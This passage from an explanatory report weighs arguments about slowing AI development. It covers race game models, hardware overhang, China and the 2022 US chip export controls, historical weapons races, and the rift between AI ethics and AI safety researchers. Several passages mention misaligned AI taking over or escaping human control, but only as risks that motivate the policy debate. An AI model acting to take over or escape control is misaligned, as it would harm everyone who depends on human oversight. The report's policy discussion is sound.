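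But a developer is rarely sure what its rival will do. A should refrain if it thinks the chance that B will refrain exceeds (9 − 10p)/(pD). In Grace's game with a 50 per cent chance of doom, A must be more than 80 per cent confident that B will refrain. If the loss from doom is 100 units instead of 10, A needs only 8 per cent confidence. So when extinction is much worse than losing the race, even a small chance that the rival will refrain can justify refraining first.

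These results depend on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot:

- A second builder adds no danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually make everyone less careful. Suppose p is 10 per cent with one builder and doom costs 100. Joining B then stops paying if A's entry raises the chance of doom by more than 8 percentage points.

- Both builders are equally dangerous. Alexander's argument is that they are not, and that a careful company which wins makes doom less likely. If so, A has a further reason to race.

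- AI creates no new wealth. A commenter under Grace's essay objected that officials and AI researchers were much keener on the benefits than her payoffs allowed. If a successful builder also gained 10 units of new wealth, the original threshold of 0.45 would rise to 0.63.

- Both developers agree about p. If B thinks the danger is negligible, it will build, and A has to respond to what B believes, even if B is wrong.

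The games also treat building as a single decision. Another commenter pointed out that companies instead decide whether to build something 1 per cent better than the best current system. Most such steps are profitable and kill nobody, and no one knows which step will be the fatal one. If 99 laboratories think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that one can still take it, which is a serious problem for voluntary restraint. Grace compared avoiding dangerous AI to not eating sand, which needs no treaty because nobody wants to eat it. Her comparison works only if developers can tell which systems are dangerous.

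### What if the rival has worse values?

Grace reported telling friends that nobody has an incentive to race if winning means everyone dies. They replied that there might be a small chance of surviving. They argued that if the other side was going to build AI anyway, and the future would be somewhat better in their own side's hands, then racing was worth it because the whole future was at stake. Grace suggested working on safety instead, since that would help whoever won. Her friends answered that the rival might not use the research and that its values were probably worse.

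She doubted that the values would differ much in the end, since any humans with a vast intelligence to use would have a similar chance of creating something good. But her friends worried about lock-in, in which a foolish rival might use powerful technology to make whatever values it held at the time control the future permanently.

Grace then built a richer model in a spreadsheet. Each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. More work on capabilities gives it a better chance of finishing first, and part of its safety work also makes the other side's AI safer. She chose an example that sounds like a strong case for racing:

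- Unaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and another 7 per cent chance of locking in something mediocre.
- The rival puts all its effort into capabilities. If it gets an aligned AGI, it has a 5 per cent chance of ending up with a bad, mediocre future anyway, whereas the careful side would always achieve the best outcome.
- If there is a mediocre lock-in, the rival has a 5 per cent chance of choosing something actively terrible.
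- If the careful side puts everything into safety, its chance of finishing first drops from 50 per cent to zero.
- Half of the careful side's safety work carries over to the rival.

Even in this case, the best strategy in the model is to put everything into safety. The careful side loses the race but brings its rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system.

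A rough check, again this report's own calculation, gives the same answer. The best future counts as 1 and doom as 0, and an unaligned AGI that causes neither doom nor lock-in is assumed to lead to the best future. If both sides race, the expected result is about 0.86. If the careful side works only on safety, the rival wins, its AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, and the expected result is about 0.91.

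The answer changes if the rival's values are bad enough. In the same rough calculation, racing at full speed beats working only on safety once a good future under the rival's control is worth less than about 86 per cent of a good future under one's own. In Grace's example, it is worth about 95 per cent. Her friends' argument therefore has some merit, since someone who thinks a rival's victory would waste much of the future's value can consistently want to race even though they fear doom.

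But a gap that large is hard to believe between American companies. OpenAI and Facebook were both in the San Francisco Bay Area, under the same laws, and hired from the same pool of researchers. Alexander's objection was that Facebook would be careless, and safety research that carries over to Facebook would directly address that if Facebook used it. Grace did not think her spreadsheet models were very good, but she considered them an improvement on the intuitions that favoured racing. She concluded only that it was far from obvious whether going faster or slower was better.

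### Would a delay make later progress more sudden?

A delay might also do harm even if everyone observed it. If developers stopped training more powerful systems for five years while chips and algorithms kept improving, a company could train something far more powerful than any earlier system as soon as the pause ended. People in the field call this unused potential an "overhang". One of Shah's main reasons for doubting that AI should be slowed was that an overhang would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

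The fear is that sudden progress would leave safety researchers less time with each generation of systems and the public less time to get used to them. Among the reasons people gave for speed, Grace listed the related argument that if developers build what they can as soon as they can, progress is smoother and no single developer can easily leap ahead.

The objection is plausible, but examples from other technologies are scarce. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for an externally caused pause followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. The war halted progress in 1939, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress brought it almost back to the old trend before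 progress stalled again.

The end of Prohibition in the United States looked like another promising example of overhang, since manufacturing had improved a great deal while alcohol was illegal. But Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper. The LessWrong discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* included the American navy between the world wars as a possible example, but other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

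AI Impacts offered some tentative explanations. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In the 1970s, for instance, biologists replaced their moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return. A pause in AI would also take away some of chipmakers' best business, so chips would probably improve more slowly.

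This makes a dramatic rebound less likely, but it isn't strong evidence that none would occur. Few technologies have been completely banned and then completely legalized again, so examples would be rare even if overhang were real. AI also depends unusually heavily on one input that quickly gets cheaper, as the falling cost of training a model like GPT-3 showed. AI Impacts still considered overhang plausible and worth worrying about, though not the most likely result of a pause.

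One commenter on Grace's essay guessed, without much confidence, that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would make AGI arrive slightly sooner, because researchers would switch from building larger models to inventing better algorithms.

A critic of slowing down can make both the overhang objection and the unilateral disarmament objection, but they can't both apply at full strength to the same slowdown. If careful companies hold back while careless ones keep building, the careless ones use new chips and algorithms as they arrive, so less unused potential builds up. A large overhang requires nearly everyone to stop, and in that case the careful companies haven't handed anyone the lead.

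Some people concluded that a careful company should save its restraint for later. On this view, a company with a one-year lead can spend that year on safety before a rival catches up, and Grace reported the argument that it should do so when its systems are advanced enough to make safety research more productive. Another commenter under her essay guessed that an extra year with quite advanced AI might be worth ten times as much to safety researchers as an extra year in 2022. That would justify holding back later instead of sooner, but the company would have to keep racing until then to preserve its lead.

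## How did China figure in the case against slowing down?

Scott Alexander called China the biggest problem with regulating AI heavily. One American law could have restrained both OpenAI and Facebook, but he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that American regulations don't affect China. He added China to his made-up example, so that readers had to choose between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048. He also wrote that the Chinese government saw AI leadership as a cornerstone of national security, because AI would help it watch its own people and because beating America would boost national pride.

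This objection runs together several claims, and someone can accept one of them without the others:

- American rules do not bind Chinese developers.
- Chinese developers were close enough behind to take the lead if American ones slowed down.
- A Chinese lead would be worse, either because Chinese developers would take fewer precautions or because their government would put AI to worse uses.

By Alexander's dates, a slowdown that hands the lead to China delays the technology by eight years, compared with four if the lead goes to Facebook. If OpenAI's caution lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, as before, the eight-year delay breaks even on safety when each extra year of research makes the Chinese system 1.25 points safer. The four-year delay required 2.5 points a year. So as far as accidents are concerned, America has reason to slow down if China is far behind, and to hurry only if China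 is close.

### Where the idea of a race came from

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game invented in China. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI called this a "Sputnik moment". The win encouraged the kind of race that, according to Alexander, DeepMind's founders had hoped to avoid.

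In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with these targets:

| Year | Aim | Yearly output of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) |
| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | Over 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) |

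Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. Companies soon found the fear useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. Sam Altman had gone further in 2017. According to the New Yorker, he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

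Kai-Fu Lee popularized the idea in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). Lee had run Google's business in China and then invested in Chinese technology companies. He argued that researchers had already made the big discoveries in deep learning, so success would now go to whoever applied them best, and that China had the data, entrepreneurs and government support to do it. Vandenbroeck gives the slogan version, that data is the new oil and China is the new OPEC.

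In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It called for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer notes that many of the commission's members were industry insiders, and their companies stood to gain from much of what it proposed.

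These sources gave American readers good reason to expect strong Chinese competition, but little help in deciding whether a two-year American pause would put China ahead. None of them contained evidence about when a Chinese laboratory might build AGI. The State Council had set targets for industrial output, Lee was mostly writing about commercial products, and the commission was worried about national power in general.

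### How far behind was China?

Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, translated Chinese policy documents and tried to measure China's AI capabilities. His AI Potential Index covers four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and commercial AI companies. He combined rough measures of a country's share of the world total in each area into a score out of 100. The United States scored 33 and China 17.

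China led the United States only in data. Ding calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States on his index. This is a fair test of Lee's thesis, and Ding published it some months before Lee's book came out. Ding called the index a first-cut estimate and warned against taking the exact numbers seriously, since he could only use measures with reliable figures for both countries.

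He also thought Westerners misread the 2017 plan as the work of a unified government. Ministries were competing for control of AI policy, and the government eventually assigned 15 offices to help carry out the plan. Local governments and companies had their own interests. The main short-term motive was economic growth.

Many Chinese strategists believed China was behind the United States in AI. According to the notes to *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, they had read three White House papers on AI from 2016 as evidence of an American lead. China responded with its own plan, which Western readers then took as a sign that they needed to catch up. The plan resembled the American papers so much that some analysts thought its drafters had studied them closely. Ding tentatively concluded that the United States might be able to shape Chinese policy, though he warned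 that people easily assume a rival thinks as they do.

People in the AI safety community knew of this work. Ding thanked Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, among others, for comments, and the Future of Life Institute interviewed Ding for *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*. Alexander's example, which puts China last, is compatible with Ding's findings.

But a national index is a poor measure of the distance between the best laboratories. Inspur and Baidu both announced Chinese models with more parameters than GPT-3 in late 2021, about a year and a half after OpenAI published it, which is much less than Alexander's eight years. The two figures measure different things, though, because laboratories that follow a leader's published work, as GPT-3's imitators did, would probably slow down if the leader stopped.

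### Would a Chinese lead have been worse?

The pessimists had a reasonable case on safety. A commenter under Grace's essay observed that AI safety had caught on even less in China than in the democracies, and that people mistrusted the Communist Party's decisions and honesty. Someone who believed this would expect more accidents if China led.

Ding had found some concern about AI in China by 2018. A book from the research institute of Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies, discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Chinese researchers were helping to translate an international engineering body's guidelines on ethical design. Other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed calls for regulation. The book and the translation work disprove the idea that nobody in China cared, but neither was comparable to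 the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

The argument from values was more extreme. The commenter under Grace's essay described, without clearly endorsing it, the view that AI turning against humanity is a smaller risk than a "nasty eternal CCP dictatorship" if only the democracies give up AI. The commenter said Schmidt had argued this publicly. The fear is that a ruling party with obedient superhuman machines would no longer need soldiers, officials or workers who might refuse an order, so nothing could remove it.

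A party could rule forever through an AI system only if it controlled that system, so the more someone worries about alignment, the less weight this danger should carry. A commenter on *China won’t win the AI race*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, stated the same condition and called it "a big if".

The China argument depends on how likely AI is to be kept under control, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a good future led by democracies is worth 1, a permanent dictatorship 0.5 and extinction 0, and an American slowdown would certainly hand China the lead. An optimist who thinks a fast American project has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its AI under control should reject the slowdown, because even a perfectly safe Chinese AI would be worth only 0.5. A pessimist who puts that chance at 20 per cent should accept the slowdown if the extra time gives China a better than 40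 per cent chance of control. Many people in the AI safety community were closer to the pessimist. But anyone who thinks the dictatorship would be at least as bad as extinction should reject the slowdown whatever the odds.

### Scientists who raced against nobody

A race can also begin because people think one is under way. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of talking about one. They thought competition could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. They wanted AI researchers to help describe the technology in ways that favoured collaboration. The paper shared a best-paper prize at a conference on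 AI and ethics that year, so the warning was respectable well before Alexander wrote.

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) described two historical groups of brilliant, well-meaning people who helped build terrible weapons because they thought a totalitarian enemy was about to acquire them first.

Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. In August 1939, afraid that Germany would build a bomb, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. The resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a comparable effort. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he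 was the only scientist to resign from the project for that reason.

In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American air force. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join the pension plan because he didn't expect to live to collect it. In 1961 a new estimate, classified above top secret, put the number of Soviet missiles at four, compared with about forty for the United States.

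Belfield guessed that these mistakes brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps ten years and long-range missiles by about five. He feared an "AGI gap" would come next, most likely as an American crash programme to beat a Chinese one that might not exist. He asked people in AI safety to check that they were really in a race before joining it, to be suspicious when officials insisted on secrecy, and to remember that no such programme could succeed without experts. He also cited research from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, which found that the United States and its allies dominated the supply chain for chips.

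Readers of the EA Forum raised good objections. One thought Belfield was judging with hindsight, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so bad that even a modest chance of it justified the Manhattan Project. Another pointed out that he had chosen two cases that supported him and merely mentioned others that did not, such as the American belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it took them four years.

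Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. He said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show which kind of mistake was more common. This limits what the essay can prove about China. Still, both programmes continued after the evidence for a race had collapsed, and that criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. Someone who starts an AI race as a precaution can't assume that anyone will stop it if the rival turns out not to be racing.

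### Could China have agreed to slow down?

Alexander considered an agreement with China like those on arms control or climate change. He wrote that it was "not technically prevented by the laws of physics" but sounded really hard. When he said this to people working on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than technical AI alignment, and he conceded the point.

Advocates of slowing down had not shown that an agreement with China was likely, and diplomacy and technical safety could both be too hard. But their reply did identify the double standard that Grace complained of, since nobody had put a comparable effort into diplomacy before dismissing it.

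Grace objected to the word "we" in the claim that "we" could not slow down because China would barge ahead. People who said this were making plans for the American government, although most of them did not work for it. She argued that if only fear of China kept the United States from accepting limits, then China was in an excellent position to reduce the risk, since it could propose that both countries slow down and expect America to agree. She thought it might be possible to explain this to the relevant people in China. Her argument assumes that Washington would agree, which was far from certain in 2022, and that Beijing would believe that it would.

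She also doubted that countries differ as much as the objection implies. Very different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies without any treaty. Human genetic engineering could make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it, and China imprisoned a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies. She expected any rational government to worry about losing power to machines whose goals nobody can check. The Chinese Communist Party, which guards its power closely, seems to have as much reason to worry as anyone.

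Her personal evidence was thin. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied. Her impression was that it felt a lot like dealing with Americans, but her correspondence was not limited to China, and she did not compare what Chinese and American researchers thought about the risk. She also allowed that persuading the public might be different in places she knew less well, such as China.

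An agreement would need some way to catch cheating, and Belfield's suggestions for detecting a secret programme would also work here. Governments could look for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, follow public spending, and track where large numbers of chips are and what they are used for.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, two months after Alexander wrote that American regulations don't affect China, the Biden administration barred companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the controls a landmark in relations between the two countries.

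The passage of the rule quoted in *China and USA Are Officially At Economic War*, from the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, concerns China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and its surveillance of its own citizens. Preventing an AI catastrophe was not among the stated aims. But Grace listed restricting the supply of computing power through trade among the ways to slow AI down, and a government was doing this to the second most important country in the field.

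People with links to the AI safety community had helped with the effort to slow Chinese AI. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, credits much of the work to a few officials who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET. So some of the community's money and former staff went into this effort when few of its members would publicly propose slowing AI at home.

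LessWrong users discussed the controls as soon as the news broke. The post *US restricts GPU sales to China* stressed that much was still unclear, because the Commerce Department would decide on licences case by case, though officials expected to refuse most of them. Commenters soon concluded that the controls were a heavy blow. They pointed to the Chinese memory maker YMTC, which depended on American tools and had lost a very large order from Apple, and to an American supplier that expected to lose up to $2.5 billion in sales. Another comment relayed an official's statement that the threshold for banned chips would not change, which would leave Chinese buyers further behind each time the best chips improved.

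One commenter on Grace's essay was less sure, and asked whether the controls might even speed up Chinese progress towards AGI by pushing researchers to find better algorithms. The same person was watching Nvidia's A800 chip as a test of whether governments can regulate computing power at all. The A800 was a version of the A100 that Nvidia had altered just enough to sell legally in China, mainly by reducing the speed at which the chips exchange data. The Commerce Department banned it a year later, which suggests that such rules work if officials keep revising them.

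The chip controls of October 2022 made it hard to argue that Washington had no means of slowing Chinese AI. American companies designed the chips, and American and allied companies made the machines that produced them. Alexander himself had mentioned another route in the same essay, noting that one government's safety standards sometimes become the international default. But the chip controls were a poor model for a joint slowdown. They widened the American lead without requiring American laboratories to use any of it for safety, and they gave Chinese leaders a new reason to doubt American offers of cooperation.

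### What the gap looked like in 2026

By spring 2026 there was still little sign of a Chinese government sprint to AGI. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. In the five-year plan published that March, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It had made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and American companies were spending hundreds of billions on data centres. Belfield had imagined a crash programme costing about $84 billion a year.

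Transformer discloses that its main funder is the former Open Philanthropy, and the article draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been warning about race rhetoric since 2018. The article's figures on money and policy are still useful. They are strong evidence against the story Altman told in 2017, but weaker evidence against the claim that China was close enough to take the lead. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, regardless of the state's plans. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the release showed that the race was very competitive. A company in that position could pass American laboratories that stopped, though with fewer advanced chips and less money, it might take much longer than the current gap suggests.

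## Why did the community not join AI ethics critics of large language models?

In 2020 and 2021, the AI safety community might have found allies for slowing AI among AI ethics researchers, who study harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. These researchers were publicly asking whether anyone should keep building larger language models, which are systems that learn to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-3 was one of the models they criticised. But the two groups formed no lasting alliance, and many people in the debate about slowing AI assumed that the safety community would have to ask for it alone.

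### The case against ever larger models

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked how big a language model can get before it is too big. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru had until recently helped lead Google's ethical AI team. She and her coauthors compared recent models ranging from Google's BERT, which they dated to 2019, with 340 million parameters, to Google's Switch-C, from 2021, with about 1.6 trillion. They thought developers were giving too little attention to the downsides of this growth.

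One of the objections in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was to the energy used in training. The paper cited an estimate that a single training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure was not typical, because it searched through many possible designs. An ordinary training run of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper also objected that the harm would fall on people who didn't benefit from the models. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, and nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

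They also objected to the training data. The developers of GPT-2 collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were under 30. The makers of another dataset threw out any page containing one of about 400 mostly sexual words, which probably also removed a lot of what gay and transgender people had written for one another. It is also harder to know what a larger dataset contains.

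Finally, they doubted that larger models would understand language. They argued that a language model learns only the form of language and has no access to its meaning, so it just strings together likely words. They called it a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning themselves, and may then trust text that nobody is responsible for. For example, Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

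Bender and colleagues recommended that researchers weigh the energy and money a model would need before starting work on it, and collect only as much text as they could afford to document. They wanted developers to consult the people a system might harm, and to hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They also wanted the field to put less effort into size and more into learning how models work. They clearly advocated backing off "from the path of ever larger LMs", though they named no maximum size and did not propose a ban on large training runs.

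Grace's definition of slowing down included moving people and money away from very large models. Bender and colleagues had tried to bring about this shift nearly two years before she wrote.

### Gebru's departure from Google

The paper became famous largely because of what happened to Gebru. In an email reported by Fortune (2020), she said she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about it at least two months before the submission deadline and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. The Australian Computer Society's magazine ACS reported that, according to employees who supported her, Google's internal reviewers had at first approved it. Google then asked her to withdraw it. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work, including work on making models more efficient.

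On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Dean said she had offered to resign and Google had accepted. Gebru told VentureBeat and others that she had made no such offer. By her account, she had set some conditions and planned to discuss them after a holiday, but her managers ended her employment at once over a message they considered "inconsistent with the duties of a manager", a phrase Fortune (2020) reported.

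More than 400 Google employees and more than 500 academics and industry figures soon signed a petition supporting Gebru, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google head of ethical AI fired over research paper* (2020). MultiLingual's *Timnit Gebru and The Problem with Large Language Models* reports that Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, another ethics researcher, in 2021, and that at least two engineers resigned in protest. When the paper came out that March, it listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" as an author.

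Gebru and Google agree that she left after the company asked her to withdraw a paper about the risks of large models. This was discouraging for anyone who hoped to criticise scaling from inside a lab. Hundreds of people in the industry did take her side in public, but they were defending a colleague and her freedom to publish, and many may have had no objection to larger models.

### Did the two groups fear different things?

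McKane Andrus, Sarah Dean and colleagues wrote in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) that the risk of extinction motivated AI safety research, while the risk of inequity motivated research on fairness in machine learning. The two fields overlapped in substance but rarely engaged with each other. Fairness researchers had their own conference, where Bender and colleagues published, while safety researchers mostly met at workshops attached to the big machine learning conferences.

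The two groups also disagreed about what larger models would be like. Bender and colleagues worried that people would trust models that were less capable than they looked, while safety researchers worried that models would become more capable than their makers expected and that nobody would be able to control them. Language models have since become much more capable, so the safety researchers had the better idea of where scaling would lead. But both worries supported the same immediate step of building large models more slowly and learning more about them first. The disagreement therefore better explains why the groups did not do research together than why they did not support the same policy.

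Fairness researchers were in one respect more willing than AI safety researchers to call for restraint. Andrus and colleagues observed that fairness researchers were increasingly open to discussing cases where a technical fix is undesirable, such as police use of facial recognition. People in AI safety had much less experience telling companies not to build something.

### Each side thought the other was a distraction

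In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times that worrying about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quoted her as representative of a faction he called presentists. He explained that their opponents, whom he called futurists, could seem just as dismissive because of how they applied the principle of equality. If all lives matter equally, including those of people not yet born, a small chance of human extinction can outweigh almost any present harm. Baum found it ironic that the same principle underlies opposition to racial bias, yet led some futurists to ignore racial bias.

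It is hard to say how much attention either cause took from the other. Newspaper space and research money are limited, so there was probably some competition, but some of the hostility came from misunderstanding. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) cite Oren Etzioni's 2016 article against Nick Bostrom as an example. They thought the two men disagreed less about when superintelligence would arrive than about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

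Safety advocates and ethics critics could have supported the same policy without sharing priorities, but the belief that the other side was a distraction gave them a reason not to cooperate. An ethics researcher who appeared beside safety advocates would have lent credibility to a fear she thought was diverting money and attention from people already being harmed.

### Attempts to bring them together

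Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They said people worried about the distant future should care about present disputes, because the resulting policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes. People worried about the present, they argued, could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to rely less on the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which mixed up four separate choices:

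- whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to study immediate effects on society or distant ones;
- whether to work on well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to extreme ones.

Some questions combine these choices differently and don't fit either label. For example, an algorithm already in use might cause inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone mostly worked on such long-run effects of fairly ordinary AI, which they thought researchers had neglected. The concern that large models would concentrate power in a few companies also belongs in this category, and members of either group could have held it.

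They recommended that researchers say exactly what they mean by the two labels, state the assumptions behind their priorities, and try to understand other people's. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarised their paper sympathetically and called the divide artificial and often a sore point. But clearer and more considerate discussion between researchers would not have slowed AI development, and none of the recommendations concerned its pace.

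Baum's more ambitious plan was to replace the old factions with "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Gebru and most safety researchers would then have been on the same side. This would have been awkward for the AI safety community, because many of its friends at the labs loved the intellectual project of developing AI. Baum illustrated the intellectualist motive with the doctoral thesis of DeepMind's Shane Legg. Scott Alexander later cited the same thesis as evidence of Legg's concern for safety.

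*Bridging the gap*, an academic paper on AI policy, came closer to describing how the two sides could form an alliance. It borrowed a legal concept, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. The two sides could have made such an agreement to limit model size, one to protect the climate and the other to gain time for alignment research.

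Cooperation was possible, at least in Brussels, when there was a particular bill to improve. An AI policy advocate there wrote on the EA Forum that his organisation, which was concerned with long-term safety, coordinated with other technology groups and had backed a statement by European Digital Rights about bias and discrimination in the EU's planned AI law. He said he had generally found people receptive.

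The academic proposals for reconciliation came mostly from people at institutes in or near the AI safety community. Baum worked on global catastrophic risks, Prunkl was at Bostrom's institute, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was at Cambridge's centre for existential risk. Ethics researchers had less reason to want reconciliation, since companies and governments already took present harms more seriously than the risk of extinction.

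### Lab ties, politics and manners

The largest models that Bender and colleagues criticised came from Google and OpenAI. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board. Supporting the critics would therefore have meant opposing the companies where many safety researchers worked.

Timnit Gebru and Dario Amodei took different approaches to large models. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Gebru co-wrote, cited an OpenAI analysis that Amodei had co-written. It found that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Amodei left OpenAI in the same month that Gebru left Google. He then helped to start Anthropic to build large models more carefully, while she continued to criticise the race to build them.

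Gebru saw the safety movement as part of that race. In tweets that a commenter quoted under Grace's essay, Gebru complained about how much money went into AI safety. She argued that talk of stopping an evil AGI drew attention away from existing harms and shielded the people who profited from the models. She also asked why OpenAI was creating a race for ever larger models. Her suspicion had some basis, since safety money had helped to pay for OpenAI and Anthropic. But ties to labs can't fully explain why the community did not join the critics, because MIRI didn't join them either, and it neither built large models nor depended on a company that did.

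Politics and manners probably mattered too, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Gebru referred to a "cult" in her tweets. Another commenter thought she objected mainly to overlapping groups of white male geeks who both promoted AGI and warned about it. The economist Glen Weyl, who works on digital democracy, was milder in a passage quoted in the same discussion. He described rationalists (the movement around LessWrong) as allies in limiting the race to invest in AI, but expected them to be adversaries, or at least unlikely allies, on reducing Silicon Valley's power. His view would have allowed a narrow alliance on the pace of AI despite the political differences.

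### Would privacy and fairness movements have limited training runs?

Alexander had imagined a much wider alliance in August 2022. He thought that some time before AI threatened humanity's existence, it would make the world strange enough that many people would want something done. Safety advocates might then ally with "algorithmic fairness proponents, anti-tech conservatives, organized labor, and anti-surveillance civil libertarians." He added that rules on data ownership might slow AI research without anyone having to attack the companies directly.

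That December two commenters under Grace's essay argued about whether such an alliance would work. One, who was in touch with movements for AI ethics, privacy and digital democracy, said these movements already opposed how companies were scaling up AI and did not need to believe that AI might cause extinction to do so. He thought working with them might not be much harder than investing in technical safety research, which he doubted would reduce the risk.

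The other commenter replied that people campaign for remedies that fit their complaints. A privacy movement that considered AI takeover nonsense would ask for something like Europe's privacy rules, not for governments to stop a company from using $10 billion worth of chips instead of $10 million worth. It might oppose measures aimed at a disaster it did not believe in. He wanted to persuade scientists that the risk was real, because he thought a scientific consensus would produce a far bigger political response than any privacy campaign.

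The advocate of the alliance answered that these movements wanted much more than the existing rules:

- Ethics groups wanted Western companies to stop using AI to gather power at the expense of marginalised communities.
- Digital democracy groups wanted modest systems that help people to reach decisions together.
- Privacy groups did not want companies to train models on personal data without permission.

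He also quoted Bender and colleagues on moving effort away from size.

His opponent accepted that some leaders disliked scaling but did not think opposing it was central to their aims. He expected that if they had to choose, they would take the more achievable measures against harms they believed in. Even a strict rule about personal data might not stop AGI, because a company could train on text written by other AI systems or on data that users had signed away in a website's terms of service. He thought worries about automation would lead to demands for payments to creators or a basic income.

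A third commenter, who had campaigned for online privacy in the 1990s and followed the field ever since, largely supported him on privacy. He said campaigners had failed to stop companies and governments from collecting everyone's data, but had done better at limiting its use. In his view, digital rights advocates care much more about what a model does to people than about its size, so they were not natural allies for a ban on models above a certain size. He thought they would gladly support work on making models better aligned with human values. The advocate of the alliance conceded that he had misjudged what privacy groups would campaign for.

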